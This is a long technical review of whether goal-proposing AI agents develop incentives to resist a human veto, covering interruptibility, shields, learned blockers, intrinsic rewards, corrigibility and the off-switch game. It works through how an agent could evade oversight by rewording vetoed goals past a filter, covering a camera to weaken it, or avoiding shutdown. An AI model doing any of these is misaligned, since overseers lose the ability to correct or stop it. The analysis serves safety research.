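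No method got both puzzles right, because in both, something changes the agent's actions. A method that ignores such changes tolerates the off switch but also ignores the damage from the whisky. The designer can get both right by recording the two changes differently. If the record shows the action the policy chose after the agent drank, instead of the random one that replaced it, the randomness looks like part of the world and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state alone, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor in the simulation experiment, who also checks what the policy does in other states.

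### Policy gradients

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which directly adjust the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. A2C is a policy-gradient method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible. The proofs about Q-learning are therefore little evidence about a language model trained to propose goals.

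Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in a game with three options worth 1, 0 and −1. A rule made an option less likely to be carried out the more the policy favoured it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54. Unlike Q-learning, it responded to the rule, but it did not benefit from doing so. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

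### From actions to goals

These results are about actions, but the model extends to goals. Suppose the proposer writes goal $g$ in circumstances $c$, and the robot then pursues goal $g'$ with probability $P_G(g' \mid \pi, c)$, where $\pi$ is now the proposer's policy. If nobody interferes, $g' = g$. After a veto, the robot pursues a different goal or none at all.

What the proposer learns from a veto depends on which goal the system credits with the result. Suppose the kitchen robot's proposer has learned reward estimates of 0.875 for "heat the pan" and 0.5 for "stack the plates". The owner vetoes heating the pan, so the robot stacks the plates instead.

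| What the system records | Estimate for the pan | Estimate for the plates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for the plates | Stays at 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for the pan | Falls to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 for the pan | Falls to 0 | 0.5 |
| A penalty of 1 for the pan | Falls to −1 | 0.5 |

If the system credits only the goal that the robot pursued, the proposer keeps writing "heat the pan" however often the owner refuses. It gains nothing by switching to "warm the skillet", because its estimate for the pan is already as high. This is the equivalent of Q-learning with an off switch. (If the owner vetoed the pan from the start, its estimate would stay at its initial value, unless a predictor like MAGELLAN's raised it because similar goals were going well.)

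In the other three cases the veto lowers the estimate for the pan, and the proposer learns to write something else. It could give up the aim and write "stack the plates", or it could reword the goal. Suppose "warm the skillet" also earns 0.875 if it gets past the filter, the filter catches a fraction $p$ of such rewordings, and each one it catches costs the proposer a penalty of $k$. Rewording then beats giving up if

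$$0.875\,(1 - p) - kp > 0.5$$

With no penalty, rewording benefits the proposer if the filter catches fewer than about 43 per cent of attempts. With a penalty of 1, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. A larger penalty therefore helps when the filter catches some of every kind of rewording. It has no effect on a wording that always gets through, and a trained proposer could come to use that wording more and more.

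This rewording corresponds to the policy incentive, because the proposer avoids the veto through its choice of words. The state incentive would correspond to setting an earlier goal that makes a later veto less likely. For example, if the filter forbids using the burner when the camera shows an empty kitchen, a goal that leaves a tea towel over the camera might make the filter more likely to approve later burner goals. Training can favour such a goal only if the reward for the later goals also counts towards the earlier one. A proposer that receives a separate reward for each task, as in Absolute Zero, would gain nothing by making later vetoes less likely.

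Ignoring vetoes also has drawbacks. If the filter misses 5 per cent of pan proposals at random, a proposer that writes 100 of them will get about five through, even if it has no incentive to resist. If a person reviews the proposals, the repeated requests also take up that person's attention. And many owners would want the robot to learn from a refusal and stop asking. But the lower estimate that discourages pan goals also makes a rewording that gets past the filter relatively attractive.

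Looking for incentives in one part of a system at a time can also be misleading. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an actor that follows the advice of a critic trained only to predict reward accurately. If a diagram shows only the critic as an agent, the system appears not to be trying to influence its reward, but the actor and critic together are. A goal selector that follows a predictor of learning progress has a similar structure, so accurate predictions alone don't rule out an incentive in the combined system.

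Kenton and colleagues also found that diagrams like those Langlois and Everitt used are reliable only if the parts that make no decisions work the same way whatever policy the agent has. A filter that keeps learning from the agent's recent goals breaks this condition, because the agent's behaviour changes the filter. A diagram drawn for a fixed filter might therefore give the wrong answer for one that keeps learning.

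### What engineers record in practice

A similar bookkeeping problem arises in research on physical safety, where a check called a shield replaces a robot's unsafe actions before they happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that takes the agent's ranked list of actions and carries out the first safe one, much as a goal selector can move on to the next goal after a veto. The agent needs no information about the shield, but the shield has to stay on after training.

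The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a critic used with a shield should learn from the executed action, not only from the unsafe one the policy proposed. Leike and colleagues made this change to Rainbow.

Other designs deliberately make the agent learn from the shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of shield on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and found that penalizing the agent each time the shield intervened improved training. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum in Q-learning's update to permitted actions, so the agent's value estimates exclude rewards it could reach only through forbidden actions.

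Both choices make sense when the shield represents a physical limit, because a good pilot should plan around what the aircraft cannot do. But if the shield represented a person's vetoes instead, the restricted update would lower the value of any situation in which that person tends to say no. This would give Q-learning the state incentive it otherwise lacks. So the designer has to decide whether the agent should plan around vetoes as facts about the world or leave them out of its estimates as outside corrections.

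### The learned blocker

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which an agent trained against an imperfect filter and lost reward for blocked actions. A person watched the agent learn to play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. The researchers then trained a small neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. Each time the blocker blocked an action, it substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

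In two games with simple catastrophes, the blocker prevented all of them and the agent still learned to play well. In a third game, where the catastrophes were more varied, the blocker worked well at first, but after about 16 million frames of training the agent was losing lives almost as often as one with no oversight. Because of a flaw in the scoring, losing a life at the right moment earned extra points. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent came across a variation that the blocker didn't recognise.

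Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for inputs that the blocker misclassifies. The agent had no model of the blocker and no plan to deceive it. It tried many actions, and training reinforced whichever ones earned points. The failure required both a reward for the forbidden outcome and a gap in the blocker. In one of the simpler games, where the blocker had no such gap, it stopped even an agent that had previously trained with rewards for causing the catastrophe.

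The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without oversight, it was 0.005.

The penalty could not replace the blocker, because agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot. As an agent learned to avoid the catastrophe, it stopped receiving the penalty, and its avoidance weakened until it tried the action again. The attempts stopped completely when learning was switched off and random choices were removed. For the kitchen robot, this suggests that a penalty for proposing pan goals would not make it safe to remove the veto, at least while the proposer is still learning.

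An agent that learns to avoid catastrophes can also make its own blocker harder to train, because it produces fewer examples to label. At first, about one in 166 of the Pong agent's actions was an attempted catastrophe, and the person needed four hours to label 120 of them. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that labelling 120 would then have taken 110 days. A filter on goals would face the same shortage if the proposer stopped writing obvious violations and left only rare, unusual ones to learn from.

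### Later work on shields

The networks in that experiment were tiny, and a modern language model would recognise many more dangerous goals. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the network, and later work on learned shields still has to deal with both dangerous actions that are allowed and safe ones that are blocked. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that using a shield assumes it is accurate, since a mistaken one can also block the best safe action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating its shield from new data, which should help with behaviour that the original examples didn't cover. However, the agent sometimes has to explore actions that the current shield forbids to collect that data, so the method gives up some safety for better information.

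*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also expands its shield as data come in, but it sets some of the data aside to certify each new version, and the learning agent never trains on that portion. The owner could easily take the same precaution with goals by keeping some labelled goals out of all training and using them only to test the filter.

Shields with a mathematical guarantee have the strongest results. All of the methods that Krasowski and colleagues tested kept the pendulum and the quadrotor safe throughout training, whatever the agent tried. An agent with an incentive to resist can do little against a shield that leaves it no unsafe action. But the guarantee depends on a model of all the system's safety-relevant behavior, and the methods don't apply without one. Engineers can write such a model for a robot's speed and force, and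 perhaps for a burner that must stay off when the kitchen is empty. Nobody has a comparable model of the possible consequences of an arbitrary goal written in English.

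## Whether rewarding learning progress or novelty creates the incentive

Since engineers cannot build a shield for every goal written in English, it matters whether the agent's reward works against the veto. Learning progress and novelty are intrinsic rewards, which the system computes from the agent's own learning or experience instead of from a task that somebody set. A veto on the goal that a robot is learning fastest takes away some of this reward. The argument that the robot then has an incentive to resist needs five premises:

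1. The system chooses or writes goals so as to get more intrinsic reward.
2. The veto lowers the reward that the system can get.
3. Some way round the veto recovers more of that reward than the permitted goals do.
4. The optimisation looks far enough ahead to count what getting round the veto would bring in.
5. The learning update registers the effect of the veto.

If all five hold, some policy that gets around the veto scores higher than every policy that respects it, which is what an incentive to resist means. The comparison with permitted goals is necessary because most replacements involve no resistance. For example, a robot that makes up for the pan by learning to fold napkins has obeyed its owner.

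Rewording a goal to get past the veto raises the agent's reward at once, but tampering with the veto usually lowers it first, so the optimisation must look further ahead to favour tampering. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward in each period is its average learning progress, which was 0.17 before the veto on the pan and 0.09 afterwards. Covering the camera takes one period, in which the robot learns nothing, and from then on the filter approves pan goals again. The robot loses 0.09 once and gains 0.08 in each later period. An objective that counts only the current period favours leaving the camera alone, while one that also counts the next two periods favours covering it, because the total gain of 0.16 exceeds the loss of 0.09, provided that the robot is still improving at the pan by then.

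### The premises in each design

The table applies the premises to the three designs, with trained proposers split by how far ahead their reward looks.

| Premise | Fixed proposer, random choice | Fixed proposer, progress-based selector | Trained proposer, one reward per proposal | Trained proposer, reward over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals chosen for intrinsic reward | No | By the selector only | Yes | Yes |
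| Veto lowers the reward | No reward to lower | Often | Often | Often |
| A way round recovers more | Irrelevant | If the proposer happens to write one | If one gets past the filter | Likewise, or by weakening the filter |
| Looks far enough ahead | No | No | Enough to reword | Enough to tamper |
| Update registers the veto | No | No | If vetoed proposals affect the reward | Likewise |

The first premise does not hold for an agent that chooses its goals at random, and random choice can still be a serviceable design. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that used learning progress to decide which object to practise with and agents that picked an object at random. Random choice did surprisingly well when every object was worth exploring. It is a weaker option when the room is full of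 things the robot cannot affect, such as a wandering cat.

A selector that follows learning progress will practise "warm the skillet" if the proposer writes it, but it doesn't plan ways to evade restrictions, mostly because such planning takes too much computation. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) described the selector's job as a full reinforcement-learning problem, in which a "teacher" picks tasks and earns the resulting change in the student's score. Solving that problem would have taken many complete training runs, and they wanted to train the student in one, so they used simple rules that favour the task on which the student's score is changing fastest. A designer who could simulate training with little computation could solve the full problem instead, and the selector would then look ahead.

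Absolute Zero comes closer to meeting all five premises. It rewards each proposal separately, so it can favour rewording but not tampering. It also meets the fifth premise almost by default, because Zhao and colleagues treat a proposal that fails the filtering stage as badly formatted and deduct a full point from the proposer's reward. If a designer simply added a safety veto to that filter, every vetoed proposal would enter the update as a penalty.

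Some systems already choose goals far-sightedly, but usually to earn reward on an assigned task. Colas and colleagues list 27 self-directed systems from 2018 to 2021, six of which choose goals at least partly by learning progress. Two others, HAC and HIRO, use hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an upper policy learns to set goals for a lower one so as to earn more task reward over a whole episode. Replacing that reward with learning progress would produce an agent that could meet all five premises.

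### How much reward a way round can win

The size of the incentive depends on the kind of reward. The bounds in this section follow from the definitions, and no experiment has tested them on vetoes.

Take signed learning progress first, where a fall in the success rate counts as negative. Let $C_k$ be the success rate on one goal at the end of period $k$. Over $K$ periods the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - C_{k-1}) = C_K - C_0 \le 1$$

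because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Matiisen and colleagues note the same cancellation in their teacher's reward, which makes maximising total progress equivalent to maximising the final scores.

Now compare a robot that gets round the veto with one that obeys it. Both start from the same $C_0$, so the extra reward from the vetoed goal is

$$(C_K^{\text{evade}} - C_0) - (C_K^{\text{obey}} - C_0) = C_K^{\text{evade}} - C_K^{\text{obey}} \le 1$$

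If the robot already succeeds at heating the pan 60 per cent of the time and would keep that skill under the veto, getting round it is worth at most 0.4 in total. (A system that pays out at every step for the change over the last $N$ steps counts each improvement up to $N$ times. The limit is then $N$ instead of 1, but it is still a limit.)

Two things can raise the total. First, the vetoed goal may be a stepping stone to others. In one of the worlds that Forestier and colleagues built, the agent needs a pickaxe to break the blocks between it and a cart, so a veto on the pickaxe would also remove the progress available on the blocks and the cart, each worth up to 1. Second, the system may keep a separate tally for each wording of a goal and start it at zero. If so, the robot can be rewarded again under "warm the skillet" for a skill it already has, and again under the next rewording. A predictor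 that recognises the skillet goal as familiar would start it near 0.6, leaving only about 0.4 to gain.

The limit also disappears if the reward ignores the sign. Let $G$ be the sum of all the rises in the success rate and $D$ the sum of all the falls. Then $G - D = C_K - C_0$, and therefore

$$\text{gains only: } G = (C_K - C_0) + D \qquad \text{absolute: } G + D = (C_K - C_0) + 2D$$

All three versions give the same result as long as the robot forgets nothing. But suppose its success rate on the pan rises from 0 to 0.6, falls to 0.2, and returns to 0.6.

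| Version of learning progress | Total so far | Added by each further fall and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gains only | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Absolute | 1.4 | 0.8 |

In a one-step selector, the absolute version protects skills that the agent is forgetting. Matiisen and colleagues found that it improved almost all their selectors, and *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also adopted it. But an agent trained to maximize the same formula over many rounds would be rewarded for letting skills lapse and learning them again. A designer who trained a far-sighted proposer on a working selector's formula could therefore encourage the forgetting that the selector counters.

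If the gains-only version had been used as a reward, Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft agent would likewise have been rewarded each time it relearned what it had forgotten.

Measurement noise has a similar effect on absolute progress. If a robot succeeds exactly half of the time and never improves, two success rates measured over ten attempts each will differ by about 0.18 on average. A selector would count this difference as steady progress. Larger samples reduce the error but delay the detection of real changes.

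A novelty reward has no ceiling even without forgetting or noise. Under the counting formula, practising one goal $M$ times earns

$$\sum_{n=0}^{M-1} \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}} \approx 2\sqrt{M}$$

which keeps growing, although ever more slowly. A hundred repetitions earn about 18.6. A hundred goals that the counter treats as different earn 100, so novelty directly rewards rewording if the counter cannot recognise a near-synonym.

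But the lack of a ceiling also weakens the second premise. When the robot can think of endless new things to do with crockery, a veto on the pan removes almost none of the novelty available to it. The incentive to resist would be much larger if the veto covered most of what was still unfamiliar. Once the robot had done everything permitted in the kitchen 99 times, another repetition would earn 0.1, while its first trip through a forbidden door would earn 1.

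### Curiosity and survival in games

No experiment with goals stated in language shows whether these incentives produce resistance, but older evidence shows that intrinsic reward can lead an agent to avoid being stopped. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for errors in their predictions of what would happen next. The team also removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying was just another event.

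The agents learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so dying earned them little reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a longer game leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, and losing the last life restores the original wall. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

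These agents met all five premises, if death is treated as the veto. Training maximised an intrinsic reward over a long horizon, death lowered the reward, staying alive recovered it, and the update reflected all of this. But training changed a policy for playing the game, not a proposer that writes goals. Burda and colleagues observed that the agents avoided death but did not measure how often each kind of agent died. The agents avoided death only because it led to nothing new, and the same reward would have favoured dying if death had opened a new level.

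The sign of the reward also matters. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses an ideal agent that already has a correct model of its world. It treats death as the end of all experience, equivalent to a reward of zero for ever. The agent avoids certain death whenever it has something to gain by living if its rewards are never negative, but seeks death if they are always negative.

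Novelty and absolute learning progress are never negative, so a far-sighted agent that maximises them has nothing to gain from a permanent stop. Signed progress can be negative. A robot that has mastered everything in the kitchen can only stay level or get worse, so a stop would spare it negative rewards. Subtracting a constant from the reward can also make an agent prefer to be stopped. If a designer subtracted 0.2 from every period's reward to cover running costs, the kitchen robot's 0.17 would become −0.03, and it would do better switched off. This isn't an attractive way to prevent resistance, because an agent that tries to get itself stopped is also hard to use.

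### Knowledge-seeking agents

The theory of curiosity has a purer case, an agent that values nothing except finding out about its world. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed it as an autonomous learner that needs no teacher to define its rewards. Such an agent starts with a weight for every computable hypothesis about how the world works, and each observation rules some of them out. Two versions in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) have the utilities

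$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(x_{1:t}) \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log \xi(x_{1:t})$$

where $\xi(x_{1:t})$ is the probability that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gave to everything it has observed. Both rise when the agent sees things that it thought unlikely.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave the knowledge-seeking agent and three others access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations. The agent that maximises reward sets its reward signal to the maximum. The agent with a fixed goal fakes the observations that count as success, and the agent that tries to predict its inputs replaces them with predictable ones. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because observations it wrote itself give it no information about the outside world.

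Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' code, so that an agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box gives it full reward as long as it survives. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, since it must stay intelligent to keep learning. But it gains nothing from survival alone, so it has reason to take risks that a pure survivor would avoid. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, with proofs only where possible.

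It concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That judgement is based on whether the agent does what its utility function was meant to make it do. The agent looks worse when judged by whether humans can control it, because it has a reason to prevent a shutdown that would end its learning.

Ordinary learning-progress agents can be vulnerable to something like the delusion box. A robot that could fool its success check would record progress without learning anything. Rewarding signed progress would give it at most 1 per goal for this, while rewarding absolute progress would give it more reward each time the recorded success rate rose or fell.

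A later version of the knowledge-seeking agent deals with a weakness of Burda's game agents. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agents change the channel at random. The unpredictable pictures kept producing prediction errors, and the agents took far longer to learn the way to the goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined an agent that doesn't count noise as information, and showed that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. A permanent shutdown would presumably be such a trap, but a veto on the pan would not, because the robot could still learn about nearly everything else.

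Like signed progress, the information an agent can gain runs out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent whose initial uncertainty has finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. For instance, an agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its whole life. Whatever a veto hides is therefore worth at most the information the agent has left to gain.

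Their main theorem covers agents that are certain to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable world, and it assumes that no course of action in the true world brings near-maximal reward for ever. Such an agent has to keep testing everything, since an untried action might turn out to be the best. With probability 1, any given event will therefore either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

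So curiosity doesn't always favour survival. An agent can avoid only the traps it has learned to expect, and exploring enough to learn about all of them is dangerous. The theorem also covers vetoed outcomes. If the owner only discourages leaving a burner unattended, and the robot keeps getting recognisable chances to do it, this ideal explorer eventually will, even with no incentive to resist the owner. A veto that puts the burner out of the robot's reach prevents this, which the theorem also allows. No practical system explores this thoroughly, so the result is a warning about the direction of the effect, but it's little help in predicting how soon the effect would appear.

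### The case against

A critic can accept all the theory and still expect little resistance from present systems. The most basic objection is that a single veto usually takes away very little learning progress. Suppose a selector always picks the best of $k$ goals, and their learning progress is spread at random between zero and some maximum. If the owner vetoes the best goal, the next best offers on average $1/k$ less learning progress. With four goals the loss is a quarter, and with a hundred it is 1 per cent. The replacement is most likely a harmless goal, like the cutlery.

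The agent may still make some progress on the vetoed goal. Forestier and colleagues' agents score each attempt against every goal, not only the one they were trying to reach, so a robot that moves the wrong object by accident still learns something about moving that object.

This objection is persuasive for narrow vetoes but less so for broad ones. If the owner vetoes the best 20 of the hundred goals to catch every rewording and subgoal, the average loss rises from 1 to 20 per cent. Widening a veto makes it harder to get round by accident, but it also increases what an agent would gain by getting round it on purpose.

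The critic can also argue that progress on a vetoed goal soon runs out. The bound above supports this for signed progress, but not for novelty or for the learnability reward, which the agent keeps receiving as long as it sometimes fails.

Finally, most current systems don't choose goals for intrinsic reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's language-model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". Such an agent's parameters stay fixed while it works. Sampling more answers or searching a tree of them changes what the agent tries, but doesn't update a model of its surroundings or steer it towards what it would learn most from. The first premise doesn't hold for such an agent, and its substitutions come from what the language model tends to write.

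That seems right for agents in use, but it doesn't cover a proposer trained by reward, as in Absolute Zero. It also describes a gap that Amayuelas and colleagues want researchers to close. They would reserve the word "curious" for agents that predict how the world responds to them, learn from the response, act where they expect to learn most and keep what they learned. Open-ended curious agents would also decide what to investigate. An agent built to that specification would meet the first premise by design, but whether it met the fourth would depend on how far ahead it planned.

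### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that vetoes a self-directed agent's goals and measures what replaces them. The closest experiments each lack part of this. Gaven and colleagues replaced an agent's goals during training but did not forbid any. Self-Guided Self-Play gave lower scores to poor problems, not dangerous ones. The Atari agents that got past a learned blocker were pursuing game points rather than goals they had set themselves.

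A suitable experiment would train each of the four kinds of system in the table above under three conditions: no veto, a veto on the goal that the agent is learning fastest, and a veto on a goal that it has already mastered. The last condition helps separate the effect of losing reward from the effect of having a filter at all. The filter should stay fixed and have a known miss rate, and the simulated kitchen should include some way to weaken it, such as a camera that the robot can cover by giving up one period of practice.

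The main measurement would be how often the forbidden outcome happens, read from the state of the kitchen and not from the wording of the goals. People who didn't know which condition a goal came from would also judge how many proposals were near-synonyms of the vetoed one, early and late in training. If the five-premise argument is right, the results should look roughly like this:

| System | Near-synonyms written under the veto | Near-synonyms practised | Covers the camera to weaken the veto |
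|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proposer, random choice | No more than without it | In proportion to the list | Only by chance |
| Fixed proposer, progress-based selector | No more than without it | More than their share of the list | Only by chance |
| Trained proposer, one reward per proposal | Increasing over training | Increasing | Only by chance |
| Trained proposer, reward over many rounds | Increasing, unless tampering pays better | Increasing, likewise | Increasingly often |

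Five runs of each combination would make 60 runs, too many for a world that needs as much compute as the Minecraft one, where a single run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. A text world like Little-Zoo would need much less, although somebody would have to add a forbidden outcome and a proposer. If the trained proposers wrote no more near-synonyms when the fast-improving goal was vetoed than when the mastered one was, the loss of learning progress would not be what drives rewording, and the second or third premise would probably be wrong.

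## Whether uncertainty makes an agent accept a veto

The case so far for an incentive to resist is based on an agent that values its own learning. An agent could instead aim at whatever its owner values but be unsure what that is. The owner's veto would then be evidence of what the owner values, so the agent would have a reason to accept it. How far this applies to self-chosen goals depends on assumptions about the owner and the agent.

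### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the term for an agent that cooperates with correction, although most goals would give it a reason not to. A corrigible agent

- tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage;
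- preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new agents that it builds.

A corrigible kitchen robot would stop trying to heat the pan when its owner vetoed that goal, and it wouldn't ask a second robot to heat it instead. It would describe its other goals plainly, without choosing words to get past the filter. If a tea towel fell over the camera, it would remove the towel or tell the owner. Corrigibility therefore requires more than having no incentive to resist, since a robot that draws its goals at random has no such incentive but wouldn't report the towel.

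Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties could make an agent corrigible, because the agent would look for ways around them, as in the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. They wanted a design in which the agent never looks for workarounds, and they thought uncertainty about the goal was unlikely to achieve this. The off-switch game is the best-known argument that uncertainty can help.

### The off-switch game

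In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for an answer. It aims to maximise the person's payoff:

| Robot's choice | Person allows the action | Person stops the robot |
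|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action only when it does some good, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$. A robot that doesn't ask can only choose whichever is better on average, acting or switching itself off. Waiting is at least as good, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

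$\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is no lower than $U$'s average or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the kitchen robot wants to heat the pan, and $U$ is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 6 = 1.0$ on average. If the robot waits, the owner vetoes the action when $U$ is −6, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ on average.

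Another robot gets 4 units of learning progress from heating the pan, whether or not this is good for the owner. The same vetoes reduce its reward by 30 per cent.

| | Robot that cares about $U$ | Robot that earns learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Propose and wait | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Advantage of waiting | +1.8 | −1.2 |

The robot that earns learning progress gets no more information from a veto than from a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar comparison with lightning. If the chance of being stopped does not depend on $U$, waiting never beats the better of the other two choices.

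A designer might mix the two objectives, giving weight $\lambda$ to the owner's utility and $1 - \lambda$ to learning progress. Acting is then worth $4 - 3\lambda$ and waiting is still worth 2.8, so the robot gains by waiting only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to wait, but also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. Self-directed agents can have thousands of goals, so the trade-off could be severe for them.

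### If the person makes mistakes

The advantage of waiting shrinks when the person sometimes gives the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

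where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'(U)$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's answers depend strongly on $U$. The second is large when the robot is confident and the person often overrides it.

In the pan example, suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the goal is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $2.8 - 4.6e$, which is better than acting if the owner is wrong less than about 39 per cent of the time.

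Tired reviewers err mostly by approving too much. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If an owner caught bad goals at that rate and approved every good one, waiting would be worth about 1.24 to the robot, compared with 1 for acting. If the same owner also refused one good goal in ten, waiting would be worth only 0.96, and the robot would do better not to ask. Careless reviewing therefore lets more bad goals through and also weakens an uncertain agent's reason to consult the reviewer.

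### If the agent starts with the wrong beliefs

The robot in the off-switch game has a correct probability distribution over $U$. An overconfident robot expects to gain much less from asking. If it thinks the −6 case has a probability of only 0.01, it expects asking to add 0.06, and even a small penalty for asking would outweigh that.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a worse error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's values from what the person does. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. This robot prefers the risky action in both cases, and no instruction can change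 its choice. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain from the other games even if everything else goes perfectly.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route where the switch doesn't work, the person's average is negative again.

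A similar error in the kitchen example would turn the −6 into +6. The robot would still be uncertain about how good the goal of heating the pan was, but the goal would look good to it in every case, so a veto would give it no reason to change its mind.

Soares and colleagues gave an earlier example of the same problem. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has an incentive to find out. It still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right aim.

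Carey concludes that obedience to a stop command should depend on something much simpler than a correct model of human values, such as one small, verified module. For self-chosen goals, that is a reason to enforce the veto outside the agent, as Yang's separate permission system does. Detours remain a problem, since the agent may be able to get around the module by rewording a goal.

### If the agent knows more than the person

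Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when an agent and a person know different things, it can be best for the agent to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and the agent wants exactly what the person wants. For example, a robot might be able to see the stove while its owner, at work, sees only a list of goals.

In the main example, an assistant has code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

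| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person follows the same rule, and the average rises to 1.75. The person can now also infer from a request that the code is modern.

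Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything the agent knows. If the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of only the first digit raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant's best strategy was then to ask less often. Giving an owner a live view of the kitchen might likewise improve the results without making the robot ask more.

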